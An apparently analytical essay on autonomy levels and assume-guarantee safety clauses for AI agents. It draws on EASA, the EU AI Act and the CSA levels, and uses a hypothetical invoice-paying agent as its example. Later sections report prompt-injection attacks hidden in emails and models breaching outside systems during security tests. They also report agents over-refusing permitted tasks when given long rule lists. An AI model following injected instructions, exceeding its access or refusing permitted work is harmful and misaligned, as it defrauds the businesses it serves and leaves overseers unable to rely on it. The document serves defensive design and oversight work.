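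A rule for doubtful cases would be just as useful in a contract between a provider and an integrator. An integrator that rounds up to the higher autonomy level at worst loses a guarantee it could have had, but one that rounds down may rely on a guarantee that doesn't apply.

### What a higher level adds to the developer's work

Issue 02 contains about 130 objectives, such as recording operational data or testing how a model behaves in adverse conditions. EASA marks each objective for all levels from 1A to 2B, for 1B and above, for 2A and 2B, or for 2B alone. Let $\Omega(\ell)$ be the set of objectives that apply at level $\ell$ to a component of a given criticality. Then

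$$\Omega(1A) \subseteq \Omega(1B) \subseteq \Omega(2A) \subseteq \Omega(2B).$$

Moving up a level can add objectives but never removes them, so a developer that has done all the work for 2B has done every kind of work that EASA would require at 1A. The duties therefore meet the condition of order. This order comes from how EASA assigned the objectives, so it doesn't show that systems at 1A have fewer accidents than systems at 2B.

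The explanation a system needs to give, for example, depends on its level. For a 1A system, the existing rules for cockpit displays are enough. At 1B, the pilot needs to understand a suggested diversion well enough to decide whether to follow it. At 2A, the system should report what it has decided or done, and at 2B it has to explain itself well enough for it and the pilot to negotiate. A person supervising a 3A system needs enough information to override it. At 3B there is no user, so EASA sees no need for explanations.

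These duties would therefore no longer follow the order of the levels at the top of the scale. A developer that lowered a system from 3B to 3A would have to design explanations that the system had not needed before. EASA still expects its work on Level 3 to increase the total number of objectives.

A developer's duties also depend on the assurance level, which reflects how critical the component is. For each objective, the assurance level determines whether the developer must meet it, must meet it with independence (in aviation practice, someone else checks the work), or may decide whether to meet it. EASA treats the two measures as largely separate and notes that even a 1A application could be safety-critical. For aircraft, it will at first accept AI only in components below the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, however little autonomy the system has.

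EASA evidently doesn't think an AI level is enough to describe risk. A provider that copied only the six levels would leave out the half of the scheme that covers the consequences of failure. For the accounts-payable agent, that half would have to distinguish a wrong payment of €50 from one of €40,000.

If a developer cannot explain or test its model as fully as the objectives require, it has to consider an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that blocks the AI's output and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA thinks this layer is more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels and for more critical functions.

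### Why this is workable in aviation

EASA expects the developer to write a concept of operations before classifying a system. This document must identify the users, their tasks, how they share the work with the system, and the conditions in which the system will operate. It must also cover situations in which the system isn't performing as expected. In service, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the limits for which its performance is guaranteed. EASA's levels therefore come with a description of operating conditions, much as SAE pairs a driving level with an operational design domain.

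The developer must also state what training and skills it assumes users have. Organisations that operate the system should make sure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI, and that users' training covers what to do when the system reports that it has left its limits. EASA also asks developers to assess whether users will lose skills by relying on the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi feared the same loss among people who approve an agent's actions. Flight schools may also need to teach the levels, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. By contrast, the manufacturer can replace its clerk with a temporary worker without telling the provider.

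EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It similarly says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need one if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check.

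Finally, the developer assigns the level, as under SAE J3016, but has to justify it to an authority that can refuse approval. Aviation organisations should also make their AI systems auditable by outside parties, including that authority, which would have helped in the dispute over whether Tesla's feature was really at level 2. Developers must also set thresholds in advance for checking that their design assumptions still hold in service. An integrator could do the same for the clerk by deciding how many planted errors she has to catch and how often to test her.

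EASA's treatment of bought-in models is particularly relevant to agents. A developer that reuses a trained model has to assess the effect of reusing it before building it into a system. If the developer buys the model off the shelf, it must also confirm that the model's functions suit the requirements and prepare to deactivate those it won't use. This process resembles integrating a safety element out of context. Deactivating unused functions is feasible for a model that only recognises runways. But a general-purpose language model can draft payments, write poems and run shell commands, and if an integrator needs only the first ability, nobody can simply remove the other two. The integrator can only withhold the tools that would turn them into actions.

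The guidance is also too narrow for agents. Issue 02 covers models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and frozen before approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, which developers use to train most of the language models behind current agents. Proposed Issue 03 would remove that exclusion, but an integrator that switches models every few months would still struggle with an approval process designed for aircraft.

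### How binding EASA's levels are

The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already using its first two concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, so the guidance affected those developers before any general rule required it.

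EASA is preparing general rules based on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published a first proposal in November 2025, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports is meant to prepare the industry for requirements on Level 1 and Level 2 AI. A second proposal would apply the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency in September 2026 as moving toward these more specific requirements.

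Some existing rules limit autonomy without mentioning levels. In aircraft maintenance, a person has to sign off completed work and release the aircraft to service. EASA expects Level 1 systems to fit these rules, thinks Level 2 systems may have to leave some actions to people, and concludes that Level 3 systems would require major changes. A rule requiring a person's signature is easier to check than any level, although the signature alone doesn't show how carefully the person inspected the aircraft.

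### The EU AI Act starts from the purpose

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't set out a scale of them. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. Without a scale, an integrator can't determine its duties from a system's autonomy level. Those duties depend mainly on the system's purpose and the organisation's role.

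Under the Act, a "provider" is generally the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, so an agent's integrator will often be a provider. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, even if it developed none of the underlying technology. The company must then manage the risks of that specific product, write detailed technical documentation and declare that the product conforms to the rules.

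Suppose the manufacturer's integrator adapts its agent to rank job applicants. A personnel officer now approves or rejects each recommendation, just as the clerk approves or rejects each payment. The agent's level on a scale of user roles is the same, but the integrator now has many new legal duties. The new purpose changes who can be harmed, and the level doesn't reflect that change.

Several of the Act's duties resemble an assume-guarantee contract, because the provider of a high-risk system states its assumptions and the deployer has a legal duty to make them true. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its performance, the circumstances that could make it risky, and the human oversight it needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training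 and authority.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a model to give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation must describe, among other things, the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into. A model provider could state a limit on autonomy there, but the Act doesn't require it to express the limit as a level.

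Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a company can't avoid the high-risk category merely by calling its system "assistive" or "human-in-the-loop", according to Popescu (2026) in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*. How people make the decisions in practice also matters. Systems that only summarise documents or detect duplicates may qualify for an exception because they don't materially influence the final decision about a person.

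The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission published them as a draft for consultation. If the Commission keeps this approach, it will differ from SAE and from Feng and colleagues, who assign roles according to the system's design, however the person behaves. Under the draft guidelines, if a personnel officer accepts every ranking without looking, her involvement would probably be poor evidence that the system only assists her. Judging by the person's behavior tests the risk better, but it is much harder for a model provider to do, because the provider can't watch the officer work.

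### Levels for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes security guidance for cloud computing. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, its chief executive, Reavis (2026), proposes six autonomy levels for agents, deliberately similar to those in SAE J3016. He offers them for discussion and isn't sure they are worth developing further.

| Level | What the agent may do | Who might authorise it |
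|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Inform people, who perform all actions | Not specified |
| 1, assisted | Carry out each action after a person approves it | Business owner |
| 2, supervised | Carry out a plan or batch that a person has approved | Manager and security team |
| 3, conditional | Act alone within set boundaries and escalate the rest | Formal review board |
| 4, high autonomy | Act alone across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Executives, with documented acceptance of the risk |
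| 5, full autonomy | Set goals and perhaps change its own behaviour | Not suitable for companies today |

The accounts-payable agent's payments are at level 1, because the clerk approves each one. They would move to level 2 if she approved the day's drafts as a batch, and to level 3 if the agent could pay invoices under €500 without her approval. She would be an approver in the first two cases on many scales of user roles, so Reavis's distinction would prevent one likely misunderstanding between a provider and an integrator.

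Reavis's levels would create duties only within companies that chose to adopt them. A higher level would require more senior approval and more frequent reviews, perhaps yearly at level 1 and weekly at level 4. The company would owe none of these duties to the model's supplier. Reavis credits the SAE levels with laying a foundation for controls that increase with autonomy. However, SAE attaches no requirements to its levels, so EASA's scheme is a closer precedent for his proposal.

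Reavis sees that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and suggests combining each level with the agent's capabilities. An agent that handles money might need approval for every transaction at level 1, limits on each batch at level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at level 3. He questions whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over financial transactions. A model provider could use these combinations more easily than an autonomy level alone, because it could test each one and make promises about it separately.

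Reavis also insists that software must enforce the boundaries. He argues that a policy that an agent should change only development systems is meaningless if the agent has access to the live ones. At level 1, for example, a separate component could hold back every action until someone approves it, as the accounts-payable agent's send tool does with payments. Enforcing the limit in software would make the level far easier to verify, but Reavis still lists verification as an open question, including what an audit of an autonomy level would look like.

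He also leaves open whether the level should change during operation. An agent might normally work at level 3 but drop to level 1 during a security incident, which could be a useful safeguard if someone is available to approve its actions. EASA's rule would classify such a system at the highest level it can reach, and a safety claim should use that level too. Otherwise the integrator could report level 1 for an agent that spends most of its time at level 3.

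### Permission modes as statements of assumptions

Companies that sell coding agents also have to tell users how much the agent may do alone, and can do so through settings. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the mode in which a person approves each action resembles Reavis's level 1. The mode in which an automated classifier checks actions is closest to level 3, since the agent proceeds alone until the classifier blocks an action. The mode that skips the checks is hard to place, because level 4 requires someone to be watching and the setting doesn't show whether anyone is.

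Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands gave separate figures for manual approval and the automated check. Each figure is tied to a product setting rather than an autonomy level. This helps integrators, who can read the setting and, if the product allows it, lock it. "Automated check switched on" is also much less open to interpretation than "level 3".

Like an autonomy level, a mode leaves out the agent's surroundings. The same setting can apply to an agent in an empty test folder and to one that can reach a company's customer database. The figure for the automated check also covers only one kind of danger in one product, and it depends on the classifier as well as the model. An integrator that calls the same model from its own accounts-payable software doesn't get Claude Code's classifier. Even if the integrator built a similar check, the figure wouldn't be evidence that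 the new check could recognise a forged invoice.

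## A clause a provider could write and an integrator could check

Neither EASA's levels nor the settings of a coding agent fit an agent that pays invoices, so its provider has to write its own clause. Suppose the provider starts with "Our safety claims hold up to L4 on the Feng, McDonald and Zhang scale." The claim, as before, is that at most one invoice in 100,000 is paid to the wrong account.

In this hypothetical example, the provider ran 100,000 test invoices, 1,000 of them forged, through an agent like the manufacturer's, with a script that approved every draft. Four payments went to wrong accounts, all because of forged invoices, which supports an error rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In a separate trial, human approvers rejected at least nine in ten wrong drafts, which lowers that limit to one in 100,000.

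### Two agents at L4

The manufacturer's agent resembles the one in the test, and the manufacturer's clerk approves every payment. Another integrator uses the same model for a wholesaler that receives 400 invoices a day. The wholesaler's agent pays the invoices that the model classifies as routine and sends the rest to the purchasing manager for approval. Both agents are at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because they involve their user only for approval or when they are stuck. Both integrators can truthfully report that they conform.

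But the provider has no evidence that its figure holds at the wholesaler. The figure depends on a person seeing every draft, and the model will usually treat a forgery good enough to fool it as routine, so the purchasing manager never sees it. With 100,000 invoices a year, the wholesaler expects at most about one misdirected payment, but it may have ten.

### Who decides, with which tools and up to what amount

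The provider can repair this by stating who decides for each class of action. For example, it could state that the agent may read and write on its own but may pay only after someone approves the payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates what an agent may take part in from how independently it may do so. There, drafting a payment is at A1, where the agent can only propose, and sending one after approval is at A2. The paper doesn't present its levels as universal, so a provider would do better to copy the wording than the level numbers.

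The line on payments must also require software outside the model to block any unapproved payment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't prevent it.

The wholesaler's integrator now sends every payment to an approver. Because suppliers often change banks, it also adds a tool that edits supplier records. Editing counts as writing, so the agent still conforms, but the approver can no longer trust the account on file. The provider therefore lists the four permitted tools by name. It also limits the credentials behind them, because the bank login that the send tool uses may also be able to set up standing orders, and an attacker who gets the login can use it without the tool.

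The clause needs a limit on amounts because the claim counts only the number of wrong payments, so a loss of €50 counts the same as a loss of €500,000. With a limit of €50,000 per payment, the manufacturer can use the error rate to calculate its maximum average loss. It handles 15,000 invoices a year, so it would lose at most €75,000 a year on average at one error in 10,000, and at most €7,500 at one in 100,000.

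### What the agent can reach

The wholesaler removes the extra tool, but its supplier records come from a web portal where suppliers update their own bank details. A fraudster who steals a supplier's password can change the account on file and then send an invoice with the matching number. The agent now has the same four tools as in the test, but in the test only employees could change the records.

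It is hard to judge how much detail such a description needs. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot. If its operating conditions mention doors but not what they are made of, they leave out that some sensors can't detect translucent doors. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse. "Supplier records" is too coarse unless the clause specifies who can edit them. A detail belongs in this clause if it could change the rate of wrong payments. Who can edit the records could change that rate, but the brand of the database probably couldn't.

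The clause should also limit which systems the agent can connect to, and the integrator should test that limit. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breached outside systems during one firm's security tests in 2026. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding left some of the test machines open to the internet. These companies know far more about AI agents than most integrators do, so a network diagram from the wholesaler's IT department isn't enough to show that the limit works.

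The provider's figure also depends on how many invoices are forged, because all four errors in its test came from forgeries. One test invoice in 100 was forged. If five in 100 of the wholesaler's invoices were forged, the model could draft a wrong payment for up to about one invoice in 2,200. The provider therefore adds the condition that at most one invoice in 100 is forged, although nobody can fully verify this because successful forgeries often go unrecognised.

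### Who approves, what they see and how often

So far the clause doesn't require a human approver, and the wholesaler, which is short of staff, gives the job of approving to a second agent that runs on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, the second agent would have succeeded on only about one in twenty of the tasks that the first got wrong.

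That figure is for handing over work rather than approving it, so it may not apply exactly to the wholesaler's reviewer. But the provider's claim requires an approver who catches nine wrong drafts in ten, and one in twenty is far below that. Pairing two different models made joint failures significantly less common, but also choosing them from different vendors made no significant further difference.

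The provider's evidence may also not cover the person who approves the agent's drafts. Suppose the wholesaler hires one approver, who gets all 400 drafts a day on a screen that leaves out the account numbers. In the provider's trial, each approver had at most 80 drafts a day and saw the account number on the invoice beside the one on file. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a contract for high-risk agents that specifies the reviewer's role and credentials, the deadline for an answer, and limits such as the length of the queue. An organisation doesn't meet the contract if it assigns the role to somebody who doesn't have time to do it.

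These terms make careful review possible, but the integrator still has to measure whether its approvers review carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The integrator can plant wrong drafts in the queue and have software cancel any that the approver accepts. If she rejects 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46, the integrator can say with 95% confidence that she catches at least nine in ten. At two planted drafts a week, 46 take 23 weeks. The provider should supply the planted drafts and base them on forgeries that fooled its model or came close, because the approver will have to catch forgeries like these.

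Some integrators won't go to this trouble, so the provider offers two figures. The first, one in 10,000, comes from the test with the script, so it doesn't depend on an attentive approver. The second, one in 100,000, applies only if the integrator has also met the conditions on approval.

### Silence, other agents and later changes

When the wholesaler's approver goes on holiday, the software releases every draft in her queue that nobody has rejected by five o'clock. Under Zabolotnii's contract, if a required review misses its deadline, the agent must defer the action or stop, and may never treat silence as approval. The provider adopts the same rule and lets unanswered drafts expire after two working days. Some suppliers will then be paid late, and this clause doesn't cover that harm.

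An agent that can start other agents may escape its limits. If it can pay out €250,000 a day and starts four helpers with the same limit, the five can together pay out €1.25 million a day. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes resource budgets with "conservation laws" for delegation, which would make the five agents in this example share one budget. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules can depend on what other agents did earlier. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* places the right to delegate at a higher level (A4) than the right to act alone within limits (A3). An agent that pays sixty invoices a day needs no helpers, so the clause can forbid them.

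A deployment may stop conforming if the provider replaces the model or somebody at the manufacturer changes the agent's instructions. For example, adding "pay urgent invoices first" would help forgers, who can easily mark an invoice "urgent". The claim should lapse after any such change until the integrator has repeated the check.

Two measures keep this from becoming a constant burden. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) moves limits that change often into a separate "operating envelope", which has its own version number and is referenced by the contract. The parties could agree on a range for the daily total in the envelope, and the integrator could then adjust the total within that range. The provider can also reissue the clause with each new model. If the new version assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one, it is a refinement, and the integrator only has to update the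 version number.

The same problem can occur within a minute if the agent changes the account number after the clerk approves a draft but before sending it. Zabolotnii binds each approval to the versions of everything the reviewer saw, so any later change cancels the approval. The clause does this by requiring approval of "that exact draft".

### The finished clause

> This clause covers accounts-payable agents at L4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, where the user is whoever approves payments. If the level and a condition conflict, the condition applies.
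>
> The provider claims that, under conditions 1 to 8, an agent that uses version 3 of the model sends money to an account other than the supplier's for at most one invoice in 10,000. Under conditions 1 to 13, it does so for at most one invoice in 100,000.
>
> 1. The agent reads and drafts without approval. People can approve or reject its drafts but can't change them, and the agent doesn't redraft a payment that someone has rejected.
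> 2. The agent has four tools: one reads the mailbox, one looks up purchase orders and supplier records, one drafts payments and one sends them. Its credentials permit nothing more.
> 3. The banking system refuses payments above €50,000 and daily totals above €250,000.
> 4. The agent can connect only to the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records, the banking system and the provider's model.
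> 5. Only two named employees can change a supplier's bank account on file.
> 6. At most one invoice in 100 is a forgery.
> 7. The agent can't start other agents or give them instructions.
> 8. If anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools, the permissions, the connections or the approval screen, the claim lapses until the integrator repeats the check. It also lapses twelve months after the last check.
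> 9. Software outside the model blocks every payment until an approver has approved that exact draft.
> 10. A draft that nobody has answered within two working days expires unpaid.
> 11. Every approver is a trained person who sees the account number on the invoice beside the one on file.
> 12. No approver receives more than eighty drafts a day.
> 13. In the past six months, each approver has rejected at least 45 of 46 planted wrong drafts.

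Write $A_i(D)$ if deployment $D$ meets condition $i$, and $r(D)$ for the share of its invoices that end in a payment to a wrong account. The clause then contains two assume-guarantee contracts:

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{8} A_i(D) \Rightarrow r(D) \le 10^{-4}, \qquad \bigwedge_{i=1}^{13} A_i(D) \Rightarrow r(D) \le 10^{-5}.$$

The clause no longer includes the words "up to" because the provider has tested nothing at L1, L2 or L3. It now resembles SAE's usage specification, which names one level and the conditions that go with it. Conditions 3 to 6 serve the same purpose as the operational design domain. An SAE level also specifies who watches the road and who performs the fallback. L4 does not specify who monitors an agent or who performs the fallback, so conditions 9 to 12 must. Condition 13 has no counterpart in SAE's scheme, where a driver keeps her role even if she falls asleep.

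Hawkins and colleagues would also want the clause to include scenarios, meaning sequences of events that the system may meet. They define an autonomous system's operating context by its capabilities, its surroundings and a set of these scenarios. For this agent, a supplier might merge with another company and change its name and bank in the same week. The provider needs such scenarios for its tests and could list them in an appendix, but the integrator has nothing to check in them.

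### The conformance check

| Condition | What the integrator does | Verifiable from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading, drafting, rejection | Inspects the approval screen and what happens to a rejected draft | Configuration |
| 2. Tools and credentials | Lists the tools and tries other actions with the same logins | Configuration |
| 3. Limits on amounts | Tries a payment above the limit in a test account | Configuration |
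| 4. Connections | Tries to reach other addresses from the agent's machine | Configuration |
| 5. Supplier accounts | Lists everyone with permission to edit them | Configuration |
| 6. Share of forgeries | Counts the known ones | Not at all |
| 7. Other agents | Confirms that no tool or permission can start one | Configuration |
| 8. Changes | Compares the change records with the date of the last check | Logs |
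| 9. Block on unapproved payments | Reads the code and tries to send an unapproved draft | Configuration |
| 10. Expiry | Matches every payment to an approval and looks for expired drafts | Logs |
| 11. Human approver | Watches approvers at work, since a script could click the buttons | Only by studying people |
| 12. Workload | Counts drafts per approver per day | Logs |
| 13. Attention | Plants wrong drafts and counts rejections | Only by studying people |

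Seven of the thirteen conditions concern settings that the provider or an auditor can inspect in an afternoon, given access. The logs are weaker evidence if the integrator keeps them, because the integrator could edit them after a loss. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that enforces an agent's policy and records the agent's actions in logs that reveal any tampering. With logs like these, the provider would not have to trust the integrator to leave the records unaltered.

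The provider could avoid condition 6 by instead promising that at most one forgery in 100 leads to a wrong payment, which its test also supports. The manufacturer could then multiply that rate by its own estimate of how many forgeries it receives. But the new promise would depend on how convincing the forgeries are, and nobody can verify that for next year's forgeries either.

### Two verdicts

The manufacturer's integrator works through the table. The agent meets the conditions on actions, tools, amounts and supplier accounts. The connection test shows that the agent's machine can reach the public internet through a route left open for software updates. The integrator closes the route and repeats the test, and the agent passes. The manufacturer recognised nine forgeries among last year's 15,000 invoices, so condition 6 is false only if it missed more than 140. The provider and the manufacturer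 agree to accept that risk. The agent can't start other agents, and nothing has changed since the check, so the figure of one in 10,000 applies to the manufacturer.

The deployment does not yet qualify for the one-in-100,000 figure. Software blocks unapproved payments, unanswered drafts expire, and sixty drafts a day is below the limit. But condition 11 fails because the clerk's screen shows the account number and the invoice but not the number on file. The integrator can add the missing number, repeat the check because the screen has changed, and then plant wrong drafts for six months.

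The wholesaler's software now blocks unapproved payments, the timer is gone, and three trained people share the approvals on a screen that shows both account numbers. But suppliers still update their own bank details through the portal, so condition 5 fails and neither figure applies. The wholesaler could qualify for the figure of one in 10,000 by holding every change from the portal until one of two named employees confirms it. For one in 100,000, it would also need five approvers, because each of the current three gets about 133 drafts a day. The original sentence about L4 would have covered both companies without requiring any of this work.

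### Enforcing the conditions while the agent runs

Software can enforce several of the conditions whenever the agent tries to act, so it can stop a payment that a check made months earlier could not. *Progent* (2025) describes one way to do this. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it depending on their arguments, and can specify what happens to a blocked call. A rule for the send tool could allow payments up to €50,000 and return larger ones to the finance department.

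Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as whether anyone has approved a draft. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules as assume-guarantee contracts in a logic of sequences, and compile them into small programs that read the agent's tool calls one at a time. In their example, a refund requires earlier approval and can't exceed $42. If the agent proposes $50 after approval, the system, ContrAgent, blocks the call before any money moves. For a finished session $\tau$ with assumption $A$ and guarantee $G$, the result is one of three:

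$$\text{result}(\tau) = \begin{cases} \text{assumption failed} & \text{if } \tau \text{ violates } A, \\ \text{agent at fault} & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies } A \text{ but violates } G, \\ \text{no fault} & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies both.} \end{cases}$$

This separation would help a provider and an integrator settle who is responsible after a loss, but only for events that appear in the agent's inputs and tool calls. Those don't show, for example, whether a clerk read what they approved.

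Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare, where written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. Without safeguards, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly refused 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and refused 98%. Putting rules in the prompt instead led to 94% refusals but reduced completions to 64%. Having a second language model judge each call led to 98% refusals but reduced completions to 24%. With a weaker model, refusals fell to 45% under the prompt rules but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so independent tests would be welcome.

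Fixed rules are also faster to apply than a language model's judgement. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy, such as paying only known counterparties, into checks that take microseconds. A rival system that asks a language model to check each action added 74% to the average running time when the same researchers rebuilt it. NOMOS also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements, so an accounts-payable agent couldn't release a payment by claiming that the clerk had approved it.

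The most impressive result is in *WebAgents* (2026), whose system blocked all 716 deliberate contract violations and accepted all 295 harmless controls. But the violations came from 61 templates that targeted guarantees the contracts already declared, and the tests used stand-ins for all external services. Rules can miss violations that nobody planned for. Zabolotnii had another vendor's model write 124 new cases for a coding agent without seeing his rules, and the rules let through 35 of the 79 cases that contained a fault. The rules had no check for those faults, so combining the existing checks differently would not have helped.

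ContrAgent has a similar gap. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other material that agents read. Their rules cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In most of the remaining cases the agent made no harmful tool call, but in 18% of them it made a call whose values were all legitimate. An example would be an invoice that causes the agent to pay the right supplier twice.

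Enforcement also can't correct a bad rule. If the integrator types €500,000 into condition 3 instead of €50,000, the software will enforce €500,000. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that the strong guarantees of recent systems depend on someone supplying the right policy, and that reliably translating ordinary language into a formal policy is still unsolved.

### Whether the level still does any work

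Once the provider has listed thirteen conditions, "L4" is superfluous for deciding whether the claim applies. The conditions take precedence over the level, so deleting the level would not change either verdict. The figure of one in 10,000 would even cover an agent at L5 that met conditions 1 to 8, because the script in the provider's test provided no supervision.

An integrator can still use the level to find the right clause. A provider may have one clause for coding agents that share work with a programmer (L2), another for research agents that consult their user (L3), and this one for payments. The level also gives a rough idea of how much scrutiny to expect, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for more rigorous governance controls at higher levels.

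A mismatch between the level and the conditions can also reveal an omission. If the clerk drafts half of the payments and the agent drafts the rest, the agent can still meet all thirteen conditions, but the two now share the work, which suggests L2. Someone who notices this should ask whether the claim covers the clerk's typing errors. The provider never tested those, so it should add that the figures cover only payments the agent drafted.

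### Whether anyone would read it

Software can read most of this contract, which helps because people skip long ones and a busy integrator may remember only "L4". *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for an agent's rules. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. The file can also record who must sign off changes and how long the company must keep its logs. A program can reject a file with missing sections or impossible dates, but it can't check whether the file describes the agent the company is actually running, so somebody still has to carry out the conformance check.

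Long lists of rules are a serious problem when a language model has to follow them from its prompt. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the agent with rules in its prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were few rules, but only 18% when there were ten or more, because it refused too many of them. With ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted tasks and refused at least 92% of forbidden ones, however many rules there were.

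The manufacturer's staff can divide up the rest. The IT department needs the conditions on tools and connections, and the finance director needs the limits on amounts and the estimate of forgeries. The clerk only needs to know that she should compare the two account numbers, and that a draft she is unsure about will expire if she leaves it alone.
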